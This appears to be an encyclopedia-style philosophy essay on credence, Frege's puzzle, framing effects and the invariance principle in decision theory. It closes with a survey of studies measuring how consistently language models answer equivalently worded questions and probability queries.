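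Using scenarios to model credence works only for a believer who reasons perfectly. "3 + 7 = 10" and "All elephants are elephants" are true in every scenario, so she must be certain of both. Chalmers adds structure and reference to contents so that the two sentences can differ in content, but her credence in each still depends on the set of scenarios where it is true. His theory explains how she can be uncertain whether Hesperus is Phosphorus, but it doesn't explain how a student can be uncertain about a theorem.

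### Do guises answer the new objection too?

David Braun replied in 2016 that Chalmers's objection resembles older objections to referentialism, and that a familiar answer works equally well against it. Guise theorists say that Lois accepts a content under one guise and rejects it under another. They can also say that Utterson has a credence of 0.1 under his "Jekyll" guise that a certain man has schizophrenia, and a credence of 0.2 under his "Hyde" guise. Each credence then goes with a pair of a guise and a content. When Utterson sees that Hyde has Q, he learns that content only under his "Hyde" guise, so conditionalization does not require him to change his credence under his "Jekyll" guise.

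Chalmers (2016), in *Referentialism and the Objects of Credence*, replies that he and Braun disagree less than it seems. By "objects of credence" he means whatever a theory assigns credences to. Braun assigns credences to pairs of guises and contents, so Braun too rejects referentialism about credence as Chalmers defines it. Their remaining clear disagreement is about Chalmers's positive theory of scenarios.

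Chalmers had already raised two difficulties for guises in his *Reply to David Braun's comments on "Probability and Propositions"*. First, we naturally say that Foster's credence that Tinasky is Hawkins was 0.5. As Chalmers understands him, Braun thinks that such statements are false and do not even convey a truth, which makes it hard to see why explanations that use them are so successful. Second, if guises are something like sentences in the head, they do not come with the sets of possibilities that probability theorists use to work out how credences fit together. Chalmers admits that this second argument is not conclusive, because the probability axioms can be stated without sets.

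Fitts argues that some of Chalmers's objections to guise theorists also apply to Chalmers's own theory. If the credence in a guise–content pair depends only on the guise, the content may seem redundant. But Chalmers's final account of content also includes the actual object, which does not affect credences either. Schwarz would drop the object and assign probabilities to guises alone. He challenges anyone who disagrees to find something Quine's Ralph does that he would not do if he only had beliefs about "the man in the brown hat" and "the man at the beach".

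Fitts (2021), in *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege's Puzzle?*, makes a more basic objection. Fitts points out that a credence function is part of a mathematical model of a person, and that we should not mistake features of the model for features of the mind. The function's domain is the collection of things to which it assigns numbers. Nobody believes a guise–content pair, but a guise theorist can still put such pairs in the domain while holding that Utterson's attitude is to the content and that the guise is how he has it. If there were too few guises to model someone's credences, there would already be too few to explain her ordinary beliefs, so probability theory would add nothing to the old debate.

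Fitts is right that we cannot infer from the probability function's domain what a belief is a relation to. We could number Utterson's opinions and define the function on the numbers, and it wouldn't follow that he has attitudes to numbers. But Chalmers has still shown that the model must treat "Jekyll has Q" and "Hyde has Q" as different inputs. Braun and Fitts accept this, but they disagree with Chalmers about whether the difference is in what Utterson believes or in how he believes it, and neither answer makes him irrational.

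### One patient with two prospects

Scientists, economists and policymakers regularly use credences, usually without considering how they have picked out the people and things concerned. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, a summary of her book, argues that this can lead them to make mistakes. If Tom does not know that George Orwell is Eric Blair, he may be confident that Orwell is a writer but doubt that Blair is. He may also be willing to defer to Orwell's opinion but not to Blair's.

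Mahtani extends the point to the tables that decision theorists use to compare options. One of her examples is a simple version of the two-envelope paradox. You hold one of two envelopes, and one contains twice as much money as the other. Call the amount in yours A. The other seems equally likely to contain 2A or A/2, so it is worth 0.5 × 2A + 0.5 × A/2 = 1.25A on average, and you should apparently swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. If we instead call the smaller amount S, each envelope is worth 1.5S on average, so swapping gains nothing. Mahtani concludes that we must restrict which tables are acceptable, because the way a table describes the outcomes can affect which option seems best.

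Mahtani's main example from welfare economics is the ex ante Pareto principle. Under this principle, we should not choose a policy if another has prospects at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A person's prospects here are her expected benefit, calculated with the decision maker's credences. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020), Mahtani shows that these prospects can depend on how we designate the person.

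Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, who have the same acute illness. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients but not which is which, so she has a credence of 0.5 that Ms Smith is Alice. She has one dose of medicine, which she can give entirely to Ms Smith or split equally between the two. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0.

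| Patient, as Penelope thinks of her | Expected benefit if the first to arrive gets it all | Expected benefit if she splits it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, treating the first to arrive is better for both than splitting the dose, so the principle rules out splitting it. If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, treating the first to arrive is better for one and worse for the other, so the principle doesn't settle what she should do. The two patients are the same in both cases, and only the way she identifies them differs.

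We could try to choose the right names for each case, but Mahtani objects that this would be a moral choice, which the principle was supposed to avoid. The problem arises whenever a decision maker is uncertain about anything, such as how a coin has landed, because she can use that uncertainty to define new names. For instance, she can call Alice "Frank" if the coin landed heads and Belinda "Frank" if it landed tails.

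Mahtani prefers to require that a policy come out better for everyone under every way of naming them. If one way were enough, the principle would turn into a form of utilitarianism, because with enough of these artificial names we can nearly always spread the total expected benefit evenly, and the policy with the larger total then comes out better for everyone. Under Mahtani's requirement, the principle no longer implies that Penelope shouldn't split the dose. It still applies when everyone does well or badly together. If two people will either both get 9 or both get 0, with equal probability, their prospects of 4.5 each are better than a certain 4 each, whatever we call them.

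Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that Mahtani's version of the ex-ante Pareto principle is too weak. Suppose that half a dose does almost no good, so Penelope tosses a coin to decide who gets the full one. This seems fair, and gives both Alice and Belinda much better prospects than splitting the dose. Now call whoever wins "Ms Lucky" and whoever loses "Ms Unlucky". The toss is worse for Ms Unlucky than half a dose, so Mahtani's version no longer supports it. Her version does not forbid the toss, and Penelope could still defend it by its greater total benefit, but she could no longer use the principle to argue that it is better for each patient, which was much of its appeal. Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk argued in 2025 that a better solution saves the principle, and that even if the puzzle were unsolved, it would do limited damage to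 welfare economics.

### What must change when she learns the identity

When Penelope finds out that Ms Smith is Alice, she has to combine what she knows under each name. Alice's expected benefit from treating the first to arrive rises from 5 to 10, and Belinda's falls from 5 to 0. If Penelope kept using the old figures, she would be ignoring what she had learned.

Once Utterson is certain that Jekyll is Hyde, the probability axioms require him to be equally confident that Jekyll has schizophrenia and that Hyde does, because he must rule out that one has it and the other doesn't. The same is true when someone learns that two sentences are logically equivalent.

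Guise theorists can reach the same result by applying Schiffer's condition on conflicting beliefs (cited by Fitts) to credences. Utterson may then have different credences about Jekyll and Hyde only while he does not take his two guises to present the same man.

He now knows that one man has both P and Q, and 9 in 10 such people have schizophrenia, so he should raise both of his old credences, 0.1 and 0.2, to 0.9 rather than average them.

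Even before he is certain that Jekyll and Hyde are the same man, the axioms limit how far apart the two credences can be. The gap can be no larger than his credence that they are different people, because only then could one have schizophrenia and the other not. If he is 95% confident that they are the same man, the two credences can be at most 0.05 apart. If he were certain and still kept his old credences, a bookmaker could take money from him whatever happened, and unlike Lois he could work that out from what he already knew.

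## Can it be rational to prefer an option under one description but not another?

Once Utterson knows that Jekyll is Hyde, his credences about the two must match. Decision theorists place a similar requirement, called invariance, on preferences. If two descriptions present the same options, a person should make the same choice under either description. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this requirement extensionality in 1982. Nearly all decision theorists accept it, and few have seen a need to argue for it.

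### Why theorists rarely defend invariance

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, rank four assumptions behind the standard theory of choice by how compelling they are:

- Cancellation: people should ignore any circumstances in which their options would turn out the same. Many theorists have rejected this.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. A few theorists have given this up.
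- Dominance: if one option is better in some circumstances and at least as good in all others, people should choose it.
- Invariance: different representations of the same choice should lead to the same preference. According to Tversky and Kahneman, everyone accepts this.

Theorists defend transitivity by arguing that a person with circular preferences would pay for a series of exchanges that left her where she began. They usually give no argument for invariance, because they build it into their account of what an option is. They represent an option as a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, so "a one-third chance that everyone lives" and "a one-third chance that nobody dies" correspond to the same list. Since preferences hold between lists, the theory cannot represent someone who prefers an option under one wording to the same option under another.

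This explains why nobody states invariance as an axiom, but it doesn't justify invariance. Anyone who rejects it will say the list leaves out something she cares about.

Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would recognize on reflection that they present the same problem. She should then choose the same way under both, even if she never reflects and so misses the equivalence. Their principle does not apply to Lois, who could not discover the equivalence by reflection.

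### Six hundred lives

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report the best-known violation of invariance in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read the programs described in terms of lives saved, and another read them described in terms of deaths.

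| Respondents | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 152 people who read about lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that no one will (28%) |
| 155 people who read about deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 people will (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the certain options are the same, and so are the risky ones. A general liking or dislike for risk can't explain both majorities. Let u(n) be the value a person places on n survivors. In the standard theory, she prefers the certain option in the first version if and only if

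u(200) > ⅓ u(600) + ⅔ u(0).

She prefers the risky option in the second version if and only if

⅓ u(600) + ⅔ u(0) > u(200).

These cannot both be true, whatever values she assigns.

Each group saw only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual choosing inconsistently. But if the groups were otherwise alike, 72% of people would choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and only 22% when they read about deaths, so at least half of all people would switch to the risky option if the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

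They still thought that people ought to obey invariance but often don't, so no single theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should. But they admitted that invariance doesn't determine which of two conflicting preferences a person should give up. They compared her to a traveler who finds that the relative height of two mountains seems to change as he moves. He knows that some of his impressions are wrong, and the mountains' true heights would settle which, but there is no such objective standard for the value of an option.

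Some psychologists also doubt that the two versions are equivalent. The sentence "200 people will be saved" leaves unstated what happens to the other 400. A respondent who takes it to mean that at least 200 will be saved has good reason to prefer it to "400 people will die". If most people read it that way, the experiment is evidence of how they understand numbers and not evidence against their rationality.

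### What the choice of words reveals

A person may learn different things from hearing two logically equivalent descriptions, which is the central idea of Sher and McKenzie's *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). Speakers do not choose their words at random, so their choice can be evidence about what they know or think.

Sher and McKenzie use the example of a glass of water that could be described as either half full or half empty. *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* (2009) reports their result that a listener can infer from the description how much liquid was in the glass earlier. "Half empty" suggests that it used to be fuller, and "half full" that it used to be emptier. Sher and McKenzie's explanation is that speakers tend to mention whichever quantity is higher than they would have expected, which is the emptiness if the glass started full.

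Suppose that half of all glasses start full, and that speakers call a glass "half empty" 70% of the time if it started full but only 30% of the time if it started empty. Someone who hears "half empty" should have a credence of 0.7 that the glass started full, and someone who hears "half full" should have a credence of 0.3. In general, if speakers are more likely to use one of two descriptions when some condition holds, hearing that description is evidence for the condition, even if both descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances.

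In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie suggest why psychologists overlooked this for so long. Logically equivalent sentences entail the same things, so it seems they should affect a decision in the same way. But participants in an experiment learn a fact from a speaker who says a particular sentence, and the fact that the speaker said "80% of patients survive" is not equivalent to the fact that the speaker said "20% of patients die".

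The same idea may explain why people prefer ground beef labeled "75% lean" to beef labeled "25% fat". Psychologists used to say that "lean" simply has more pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the possibility that shoppers instead take "75% lean" to imply that ground beef is normally less lean. A patient might similarly take "80% survive" as a sign that her doctor thinks this is a good rate. *Framing provides reasons* (2022) describes such wordings as implicit testimony, which a rational listener would take into account.

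This defense seems right for many cases, but it gives no reason to reject the invariance of attitudes to contents. The patient can be equally confident that 80% survive and that 20% die. The wording changes her evidence about something else, such as how the treatment compares with others. If she learned that the doctor had tossed a coin to decide which sentence to use, she could infer nothing about the doctor's opinion from the wording, and she would have no excuse of this kind for preferring the treatment under only one wording. Sher and McKenzie therefore keep a revised principle of invariance, on which descriptions that carry the same information should lead to the same decision.

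What "half empty" suggests about the past may be part of the sentence's meaning. If so, "half empty" and "half full" differ in content, and invariance doesn't apply to them. Philosophers of language disagree about where to draw the line between what a sentence means and what a speaker conveys by using it, and Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses such pairs as a test case.

The defense is weaker for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie say it is less clear whether leaked information matters in choices between a certain and a risky option. In the version that says "200 people will be saved", both programs mention people being saved, so even if a respondent takes the wording as a recommendation, it isn't obvious which program it favors.

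### Agamemnon's choice

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects invariance itself. He accepts that people in the classic experiments usually fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent, but he is interested in people who know that they are. In *Agamemnon and Climate Change* (2020), he defines quasi-cyclical preferences as preferring A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome framed in two ways. He developed the argument in a 2022 article that drew many commentaries.

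One of his examples comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy, but there is no wind. A prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis is responsible and that the fleet can sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. According to Bermúdez, both of these are true of him:

- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

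Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will is murdering his daughter, so he does not have Lois's excuse.

Bermúdez gives two reasons for thinking that Agamemnon could be rational. The first is that we always think of an outcome in some way or other, so our preferences are about outcomes framed in certain ways. The second is that preferences rest on reasons, and different frames bring out different reasons. Macbeth can see a reason to kill King Duncan only while he thinks of the killing as bravely taking the throne. When he thinks of himself as Duncan's host and kinsman, he barely sees that reason. Bermúdez holds that a person facing a complicated decision ought to be sensitive to every reason that bears on it, and may therefore have to frame it in more than one way. Someone whose conflicting preferences arise this way has formed them rationally.

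The second reason seems right about deliberation. Agamemnon would be deliberating badly if he thought only about the winds, or only about his daughter. But it doesn't follow that a good deliberator should end up with both preferences. We could equally say that he should consider the killing under both descriptions and then form one preference that takes account of both.

### Are these really conflicting preferences?

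In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau thinks we have misread the two sentences about Agamemnon. People who say they prefer coffee to tea mean that they prefer it other things being equal, so they can consistently choose tea over an expensive, watery coffee. Similarly, Agamemnon prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, other things being equal. At Aulis other things are not equal, because the goddess has demanded the murder. Both sentences can therefore be true whichever option he prefers there.

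Lau adds that, all things considered, it is rational for Agamemnon to kill Iphigenia, but Lau's reply works just as well if Agamemnon ought to refuse.

Another way to put the objection is that Agamemnon has competing reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that he gives a value of 8 to obeying the goddess and saving the expedition, −10 to his daughter's death at his hands, and −5 to failing his people. The sacrifice scores 8 if he thinks of it only as following Artemis's will and −10 if he thinks of it only as murder, so it ranks above failing his people under the first description and below it under the second. But each score counts only part of what he cares about. The total is −2, which is better than −5, so on these figures he prefers the sacrifice however anyone describes it.

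Bermúdez would deny that Agamemnon can always add up the parts. In Bermúdez's cases, the frames engage such different emotions and values that the person can't combine them into a larger frame. Duty to a goddess and love for a daughter, for example, may have no common scale. If so, it would be more natural to say that Agamemnon has no overall preference than that he has two opposed ones.

Sher and McKenzie (2022) develop a reply along these lines in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*. They point out that invariance presupposes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They doubt this assumption and think that rejecting it makes room for rational framing effects. For example, someone with no settled preference between two careers might choose the first when it is described as an adventure, but the second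 when the first is described as a risk. Neither choice would go against a preference she already had. Their reply is more sympathetic to Bermúdez than Lau's is, since they allow that a description may reasonably tip a choice. But they allow this because the person's preferences leave the matter open, whereas Bermúdez's Agamemnon has definite preferences on both sides.

The most direct objection is that someone who knows two descriptions present the same outcome can judge the outcome itself. Bermúdez replies that no description is neutral. His critics can grant this, because Agamemnon only needs a description that includes everything that matters to him, such as "I kill my daughter because Artemis demands it, and the fleet sails." The wording may still favor one side, but it includes both the goddess's demand and the killing. If he can form a preference about the outcome under this description,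 he has more reason to follow it than either preference he formed while attending to only part of the outcome.

### Resisting temptation

Bermúdez's argument looks stronger in everyday cases of self-control. When her alarm goes off, a woman who wants to get fit prefers another hour in bed to the distant benefits of exercise. But she also prefers having resisted temptation to the extra hour, and she knows that having resisted temptation and getting the benefits of exercise are the same outcome. She gets up because she thinks of that outcome as having resisted temptation. Bermúdez says that she is rational because she does what she most prefers.

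There is good evidence that this kind of reframing can change behavior. In a 1975 experiment that Bermúdez discusses, children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Those told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, or of pretzels as little brown logs, waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think of the treats as chewy or crunchy waited 5. This shows that descriptions can help people to wait, which could be a good reason for using them, but not that the value of the treat depends on the description.

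Lau answers that if resisting temptation is valuable, its value was part of the outcome all along. When the woman thought only about fitness, she underestimated what she would gain by getting up. Reframing the choice corrected a mistake, so it gives no reason to think she should value one outcome in two ways.

Lau accepts that framing effects can be rational in a different way. Some projects may succeed only if people approach them with the right outlook, such as the belief that intelligence can grow with effort. People then choose the project together with the outlook, which is a different option from the same project without it. Tversky and Kahneman made a related point in 1981. An unexpected expense may hurt less if we think of it as the cost of some benefit than as a plain loss, so the frame can change how we experience the outcome.

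If we always save invariance by counting the description as part of the outcome, no two descriptions ever present the same outcome, and nobody can violate invariance. Respondents in the disease problem, for example, would face different outcomes depending on whether they read about lives saved or deaths. To keep the principle from becoming empty, we should count the description only if it affects what happens, as an encouraging outlook may. The description in the disease problem should not count, because whether 400 people are dead does not depend on which version a respondent read.

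### Could someone exploit Agamemnon?

Suppose Agamemnon has ordered the fleet home, which means failing his people, and an adviser charges him a gold coin for each change to the order. The adviser offers to change it to "Follow Artemis's will". Agamemnon prefers that to failing his people, so he pays. The adviser then points out that the new order is to murder his daughter, and offers to change it back. Agamemnon prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, so he pays again and ends up with the original order and two fewer coins.

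Bermúdez answers that quasi-cyclical preferences do not form a circle. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would rather have something else whichever she picks. Agamemnon's ranking, by contrast, has a top (following Artemis's will) and a bottom (murdering his daughter). It becomes a circle only if we treat the top and the bottom as a single item, as invariance would require, and Bermúdez denies that they are one.

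He is right about the structure of the ranking, but the adviser needs only a king who acts on whichever description he heard last, even if the ranking contains no circle. An Agamemnon who keeps both descriptions in mind might refuse to pay the second coin, or even the first, but we can't infer that from his two preferences alone. He would need a further view about which description should matter more. Without one, doing what he most prefers also brings about what he least prefers, so the ranking can't guide him even if no adviser is trying to cheat him.

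The woman who gets up to exercise is less vulnerable to a money pump. She has a reason to act on the description that includes the value of resisting temptation rather than the one that omits it. But this is Lau's explanation of her case, and it requires only one preference about the whole outcome.

### Knowing that the descriptions are equivalent

Whether a difference in preference is a fault depends mostly on whether the person knows the descriptions are equivalent. Lois doesn't know, so she may reasonably prefer an evening with Superman to an evening with Clark Kent. Most respondents in the disease problem presumably don't notice the equivalence either, but they could work it out with quick arithmetic. Their mistake is an ordinary lapse of attention, like that of the physicians Berto and Özgün model in their logic, who think about survival and forget mortality. Tversky and Kahneman allow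 that acting on the first description that comes to mind can sometimes be reasonable, because looking for others takes effort.

Another of their experiments shows how much the knowledge can matter. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Altogether, 73% made both of these choices, and only 3% rejected both. Combining the bets gives the following prospects:

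| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The popular pair | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| The unpopular pair | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular pair is better by $10 whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined prospects to another 86 people, all of them chose the unpopular pair. Nobody defended the popular pair as the result of an equally good way of looking at the choice.

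Bermúdez notes that people in the classic experiments usually revise their answers when someone points out the effect, and that the effect is smaller when they see both wordings at once. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks that rational framing effects may be more common than Bermúdez supposes, and that moral reasons may explain some of the classic results. A respondent may also see both wordings without realizing that they are equivalent, for instance if she thinks that "400 people will die" implies that someone has decided which 400.

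If she does realize that the descriptions are equivalent, she has to explain why her preference should still differ. She may have learned something from the speaker's choice of words, or she may care about a feature of the outcome that only one description mentions. In the first case she has extra evidence, and in the second she should take the feature into account under both descriptions. If neither applies, she has no reason to prefer the certain program when she reads about lives saved and the risky one when she reads about deaths. She still has to decide whether saving 200 people for certain is better than a one-third chance of saving all 600, which the equivalence of the descriptions doesn't settle.

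## How do language models respond to equivalent wordings?

Each respondent in the disease problem saw only one version. Researchers can give the same language model both versions in separate conversations. A model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the first version doesn't affect its answer to the second.

Models usually pick each word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers therefore have to turn the randomness off or measure how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. They also have to check that the wordings are equivalent. Some pairs are equivalent in content, because they ask exactly the same thing. Others are equivalent only in intent, meaning that the researcher wants the same answer to both but a careful reader could find a difference, so a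 model that answers them differently may not have made a mistake.

### Paraphrases of one question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, 13 models answered factual and mathematical questions, each worded in several ways. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the 13, also wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. Human annotators compared about 1,250 pairs and judged 92–98% of them equivalent in meaning, depending on the question set. The models answered without random sampling, so a changed answer must have come from the wording.

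The researchers graded each answer as right or wrong, and for factual questions they added a third grade for declining to answer. Some of the results, in percent of questions, were:

| Model and questions | Right in the original wording | Right by majority over all wordings | Original grade differs from the majority grade | Wordings received conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, school math problems | 94 | 94 | 3 | 15 |
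| GPT-4.1, obscure facts | 38 | 38 | 14 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, common misconceptions | 17 | 17 | 23 | 39 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, school math problems | 63 | 60 | 18 | 48 |

Rewording the questions hardly changes a model's overall accuracy, because the model gets about as many questions newly right as newly wrong. The first two columns of figures therefore understate how much wording affects its answers.

The grades are a rough guide to whether a model's opinion changed. A model that answers one wording incorrectly and declines to answer another gets conflicting grades, although it may have had no settled opinion either time. A model that names two different wrong people gets the same grade twice. Because a single faulty paraphrase is enough to produce a conflict, faulty paraphrases may account for some of GPT-4.1's 15% on school math. The researchers repeated their checks with stricter judges, however,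 and reached the same conclusions.

Wording mattered less on subjects a model handled well. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the harder math problems, and its grades conflicted on only 8% of them, compared with 30% of the questions about obscure facts. But a model can also be consistent by declining to answer. Qwen 2.5 7B declined almost every question about obscure facts, and its grades conflicted on only 5% of them.

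Among six sizes of Qwen3, the larger models were more consistent, and each model was more consistent when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

The researchers think models often have knowledge that only some wordings bring out, because models that failed a question's original wording often got at least one other wording right. But trying several wordings also gives a model several chances to be right, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also had seven models paraphrase each question before answering it, and six then got more right. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9% to 12%, but its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, so it was mostly guessing more often.

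### Probabilities for a claim and its opposite

Some researchers simulate public opinion with groups of language models. Each model receives a claim, its own previous probability for the claim and its neighbors' probabilities, then gives an updated probability. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, rewrote the claim as its opposite and replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. The new prompt conveys the same information, so the two answers should add up to one. If a token must be either red or blue, a model that gives 0.7 to "The token is red" should give 0.3 to "The token is blue".

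Imel and Qi tested three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Qwen's answers for a claim and its negation added up to 1.18 on average, instead of 1, across 2,304 prompts from a running simulation, and to 1.19 on 48 real, fact-checked claims. Individual pairs were off by more than this suggests, 0.33 on average, because totals above and below 1 partly cancel out. Some of the negations that Imel and Qi wrote for the real claims also changed the tense or modality, so those pairs were meant to be equivalent but are not.

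For a cleaner test, Imel and Qi invented 24 situations with exactly two possible outcomes, like the red or blue token, so that the two prompts carried the same information. They also wrote a paraphrase of each description. In all three models, the total probability of the two outcomes differed from 1 by two to ten times as much as a paraphrase changed an answer.

Yet when the prompt included a record of what had happened, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs and 210 of Llama's added up to exactly one. Qwen's average gap was still 0.17. Since three quarters of its pairs had no gap, the rest must have been off by about two thirds on average, which is as bad as giving 0.83 to both red and blue. So Qwen was usually consistent but occasionally far off, which is not what we would expect if its probabilities were just a little vague. Gemma's gap, by contrast, grew when the record was included.

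Trouble with the word "not" can't fully explain these results, since the main test described both outcomes positively. When Imel and Qi used an explicit negation instead, Qwen and Llama became less consistent, but Gemma became more consistent. Chance doesn't explain the results either, since in a follow-up on six of the situations, Qwen gave the same answer all 80 times to each prompt that included the evidence. Reminding the models that the outcomes were complementary helped Gemma but widened Qwen's gap by about 0.1 when there was no evidence.

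We can make the two answers consistent by averaging the first with one minus the second, so that answers of 0.8 for red and 0.4 for blue become 0.7 and 0.3. Imel and Qi tried this in a five-round simulation, but the averaged answers ended up more accurate than the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models. As with conflicting preferences, we can know that two answers are inconsistent without knowing which one to change.

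### Betting against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, extended this kind of test to larger sets of claims. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate conversation. Then they calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the model's answers.

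In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together, although the first two add up to 0.7833. At these prices, a bookmaker can buy a third of a bet that pays $1 on each range and sell a third of the same bet on the combined range. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, and the bookmaker keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents.

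For a single event and its opposite, a bookmaker's guaranteed profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. The average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A bookmaker would make these profits from sums of about 1.004 and 1.4. The other 13 models fell in between, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, the newest models in any of these experiments. Newer models were therefore not always more coherent, although across the 15 models the more coherent ones tended to forecast more accurately.

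These questions are logically related but not equivalent. Andrews and Sarkar came closer to testing equivalent wordings when they added an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. They tried this only with GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the seven remarks made its answers significantly less coherent, and the worst increased the guaranteed profit by an order of magnitude. Randomness explains little of this effect, since 95% of the model's answers to the basic questions stayed the same across five attempts.

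Prompts with and without such a remark are equivalent only in intent. "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" might be weak evidence that the stock will rise, much as a doctor's choice of words can be evidence about a treatment. That could justify a change in the model's answers, but the 14 answers should still fit together, because the remark reveals the same thing about the stock in every conversation. Incoherence is easier to excuse with one of the most damaging remarks, that the person's "gut says the probability is around 70%". Andrews and Sarkar attached it to every question, so it suggested 70% for both an event and its opposite, and a model that gave it any weight would be pulled toward incoherence.

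### Asking in one conversation or in several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested extensionality directly. They wrote ten pairs of questions about future events, with the two questions in each pair meant to be equivalent. Three models gave probabilities for them, first in separate conversations and then in a single one. Two of the pairs produced these answers in separate conversations:

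| Wordings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a conflict between India and Pakistan cause "at least 1,000 deaths" / a death toll of "four figures"? | 3% / 10% | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% |
| Will courts "block" / "strike down" restrictions on mail-in ballots? | 30% / 35% | 60% / 70% | 70% / 60% |

All three models failed on the questions about deaths, which are equivalent in content. The questions about courts were meant to be equivalent, but they are not, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Striking it down should therefore be no more likely than blocking it. Gemini and Gemma rated striking it down as more likely, so their answers were incoherent even on a strict reading of the questions. Qwen's answers were sensible, but the test counted them as a failure too. Another pair, about whether Nvidia's share price will "close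 below" $100 and whether it will "dip under" $100, is also not equivalent, because the price could dip at noon and recover by the close.

Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, as a violation, and kept some randomness in the models' answers. Some of the violations would presumably have occurred even if they had asked the same question twice in the same words.

They also tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one, and whether models gave a more demanding event a higher probability than a less demanding one. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, nearly every model violated each of these requirements more than half the time. In a single conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma had only one violation in 30 tests. Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect with GPT-OSS-120B, whose incoherence fell almost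 to the level that rounding alone would produce when they asked all 14 questions about a stock together.

A model that can see its earlier answer may copy it, so agreement between two paraphrases in one conversation is weak evidence of consistency. Copying can't explain the result with 14 questions, because a coherent set of answers contains many different numbers that have to add up correctly. These models can evidently make their probabilities fit together, but they often don't when they see the questions one at a time. Framing effects in people also shrink when they see both wordings at once.

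### Names and translations

A language model may also fail to connect two names for one thing, or wordings in two languages, as Kripke's Pierre does. In an early test of this, *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 write its own paraphrases and translations of simple factual questions. They reasoned that if the model treated a paraphrase as equivalent when writing it, it should also do so when answering it. They based the idea loosely on Frege's notion of sense.

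Ohmer and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers to a question and to its own English paraphrase of that question, using its answers to identical repeated questions as a baseline. When asked who won Olympic medals in downhill skiing, it gave the same answer 88.9% of the time to an identical question, but only 61.5% of the time to a paraphrase. In one case it named Brigitte Oertli in reply to the original question and Karin Dedler in reply to the paraphrase. The wording therefore made a large difference beyond chance, though models have improved greatly since then.

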